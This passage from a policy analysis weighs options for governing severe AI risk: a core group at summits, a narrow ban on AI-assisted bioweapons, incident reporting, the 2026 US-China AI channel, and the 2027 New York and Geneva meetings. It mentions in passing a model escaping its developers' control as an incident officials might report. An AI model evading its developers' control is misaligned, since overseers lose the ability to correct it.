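The main objection to a core group is that it repeats the exclusion that broad forums were meant to fix. The suggested list has no member from Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were all at Bletchley. An AI-assisted pandemic would reach these countries too, but they would have no say in the rules meant to prevent it. Even Switzerland is missing, so it could not have bid to host the 2027 summit.

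Velasco and colleagues expect complaints about "a small club of rich countries". They answer that a smaller group can agree on action more easily, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. Those countries could also join Track 2, and the core group would review its membership criteria periodically.

This argument is good on efficiency but weaker on fairness, because a seat in Track 2 gives a government no say over how developers test frontier models. A broad summit doesn't guarantee influence either. *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* reports that the organisers in New Delhi kept civil society out on the day of the prime minister's speech, and finds that government decision-making has been disconnected from civil society at every summit. The core group could reduce the unfairness by promising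 to share test results with any country where a model is available, as the governments behind the Bletchley testing statement planned to do when it was safe.

### One narrow rule for every country

On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes the ban as a first step. Governments would next build systems to verify each other's promises, and then a global alert system for AI incidents.

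Almost every government could support the ban, because none openly defends biological weapons. But the ban might change little, because nearly all states have already promised, under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, never to develop such weapons by any method. That convention has no system of inspections.

A new agreement would add more if it dealt with the companies whose models could help a terrorist. Each government could promise that developers on its territory will test whether a model helps people make pathogens, and will block that help before release. But this would be a promise to regulate, and reluctant governments have avoided such promises in broader texts too. Verification could cause another dispute, because a country might suspect inspectors of looking for reasons to cut off its supply of chips. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Council that safety measures must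 not become "instruments of denial of technology".

The wording of a ban would probably last, since no government would want to be seen repealing it, but its effect is less certain. A promise alone would be at level 3 on the strength scale, and a standing procedure for checking compliance would raise it to level 4.

Incident reporting is another narrow subject with wide support. Yoshua Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for rapid reporting. The think tank Strategic Foresight Group recommends reports within 72 hours, according to the Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). Other governments could use these reports to look for the same fault in systems they rely on, though the rule would not prevent the first accident. A deadline is also easier to enforce than a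 general promise of safety, because missing it is hard to dispute once the incident becomes known.

### What the US and China have put in writing

Talks between the US and China involve only two governments, but most frontier developers are based in those two countries. If both governments promised to test frontier models, that would cover more of the danger than the same promise from 50 countries without such developers.

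The US and Chinese leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI during Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue began in New York in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng. Roytburg reports that the US proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

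Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week produced a written result. The seventh item on the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), establishes an AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", schedules another exchange for November and promises a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

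The rest of the list includes tariffs, Iran, illegal drugs and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. This very broad agenda still left room for a new channel on AI incidents when only two governments had to agree. But the text does not mention any severe risk or define an incident. Although officials could use the channel to report a model that had escaped its developers' control, the text is at level 0 for the same reason as the resolution that created the UN's scientific panel.

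After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC about a further agreement. He said the two governments want a person to take part in any decision to start a major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Even if both governments honour it, it would not stop a criminal from misusing a commercial model, because it concerns decisions by armed forces.

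There are good reasons to doubt that these arrangements will last. Before the September meeting, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) said that recent talks between the two governments had "yielded little other than frustration", but argued that they should build channels before the dangers became harder to ignore. On the day of his September talks with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Either government could stop answering the other's calls without breaking a promise to any third party.

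| Option | Participation | Strength of the promise | Likely durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-track summit | About 16 core members, with many others in Track 2 | Could reach level 3 or 4, but a core member can refuse | Moderate, with permanent staff to track promises |
| Ban on using AI for biological weapons | Potentially every state | Level 3, but adds little without tests or checks | High for the wording, uncertain for its effect |
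| US-China talks, by late November 2026 | Two states with most frontier developers | Level 0 in writing, despite a useful channel | Low while it depends on relations between two leaders |

Governments could combine these options. If the US and China agreed on what counts as a serious incident, a core group at the summits could adopt their definition and the UN could offer it to every country. The two governments with the most to report would then have accepted the definition before anyone asked other countries to.

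### New York, May 2027

The UN will hold its second Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation expects the Dialogue's co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance. That is harder than producing a summary of views like the one that followed the first Dialogue, but the mandate does not require severe risk to be one of the priority areas.

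In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Paula Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026), who co-chaired the first Dialogue's safety session, suggest how the Dialogue could include severe risk. They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also want a formal channel to bring the scientific panel's evidence into the negotiations before May, and a common baseline for safety built from existing texts. Two of the texts they name, the G7's Hiroshima Code and the promises companies made in Seoul, deal with severe risks, so the baseline could bring specific wording on weapons and cyberattacks into a UN process that has never had any.

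They also propose a trust fund to help poorer countries and organisations take part. This could win support for the baseline among developing countries, although they do not make either conditional on the other. The US is a more likely obstacle, since Trump told the General Assembly in September that his government rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The clearest sign of progress in New York would be a common understanding that names particular severe risks. A permanent place on the Dialogue's agenda for the panel's findings on those risks would matter more in the long run, especially if governments had to respond to those findings. Governments could also agree on a definition of a serious AI incident and each name an office to receive reports.

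### Geneva, June 2027

The fifth AI summit takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, lists two priorities: prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has returned after being left out of the New Delhi declaration. The published plans do not name any severe risk, but the organisers say they have left the framework open enough to respond to new developments.

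Swiss leaders have so far emphasised other concerns. Speaking for about 40 countries in July 2026, the minister Albert Rösti listed arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats to recognise, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also wants the summit to emphasise participation by developing countries. In October, President Guy Parmelin called India a key partner for Geneva and supported fair access to AI's benefits, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

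The Swiss plans give more attention to what happens after the summit. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council promises partnerships and joint approaches with a "lasting impact beyond the summit". It also appoints Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to coordinate the preparations. Contributors to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a report on a roundtable and written submissions, asked for practical tools that would remain useful afterwards. This aim would cover tools for translating school textbooks as well as tools for testing frontier models.

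The wording of the Geneva text will show how secure a place severe risk has:

| Wording in the Geneva text | Level | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe AI", or praise for the Bletchley summit | 0, or 1 on a generous reading | Little, since the Paris statement had both |
| A sentence on biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | 2 | Governments can again agree to name the dangers |
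| A promise to finish the Seoul thresholds by the 2028 summit, with a named institution to draft them | 3 | Somebody is responsible for the work between summits |
| A permanent secretariat or core group that must report on severe risks at every summit | 4 | The next host would have to drop the subject openly |

The New York meeting comes about seven weeks before the Geneva summit. If governments agree on a definition of "serious incident" in May, Swiss negotiators could reuse it in June as agreed language. A government that had just accepted the definition at the UN would find it awkward to object.
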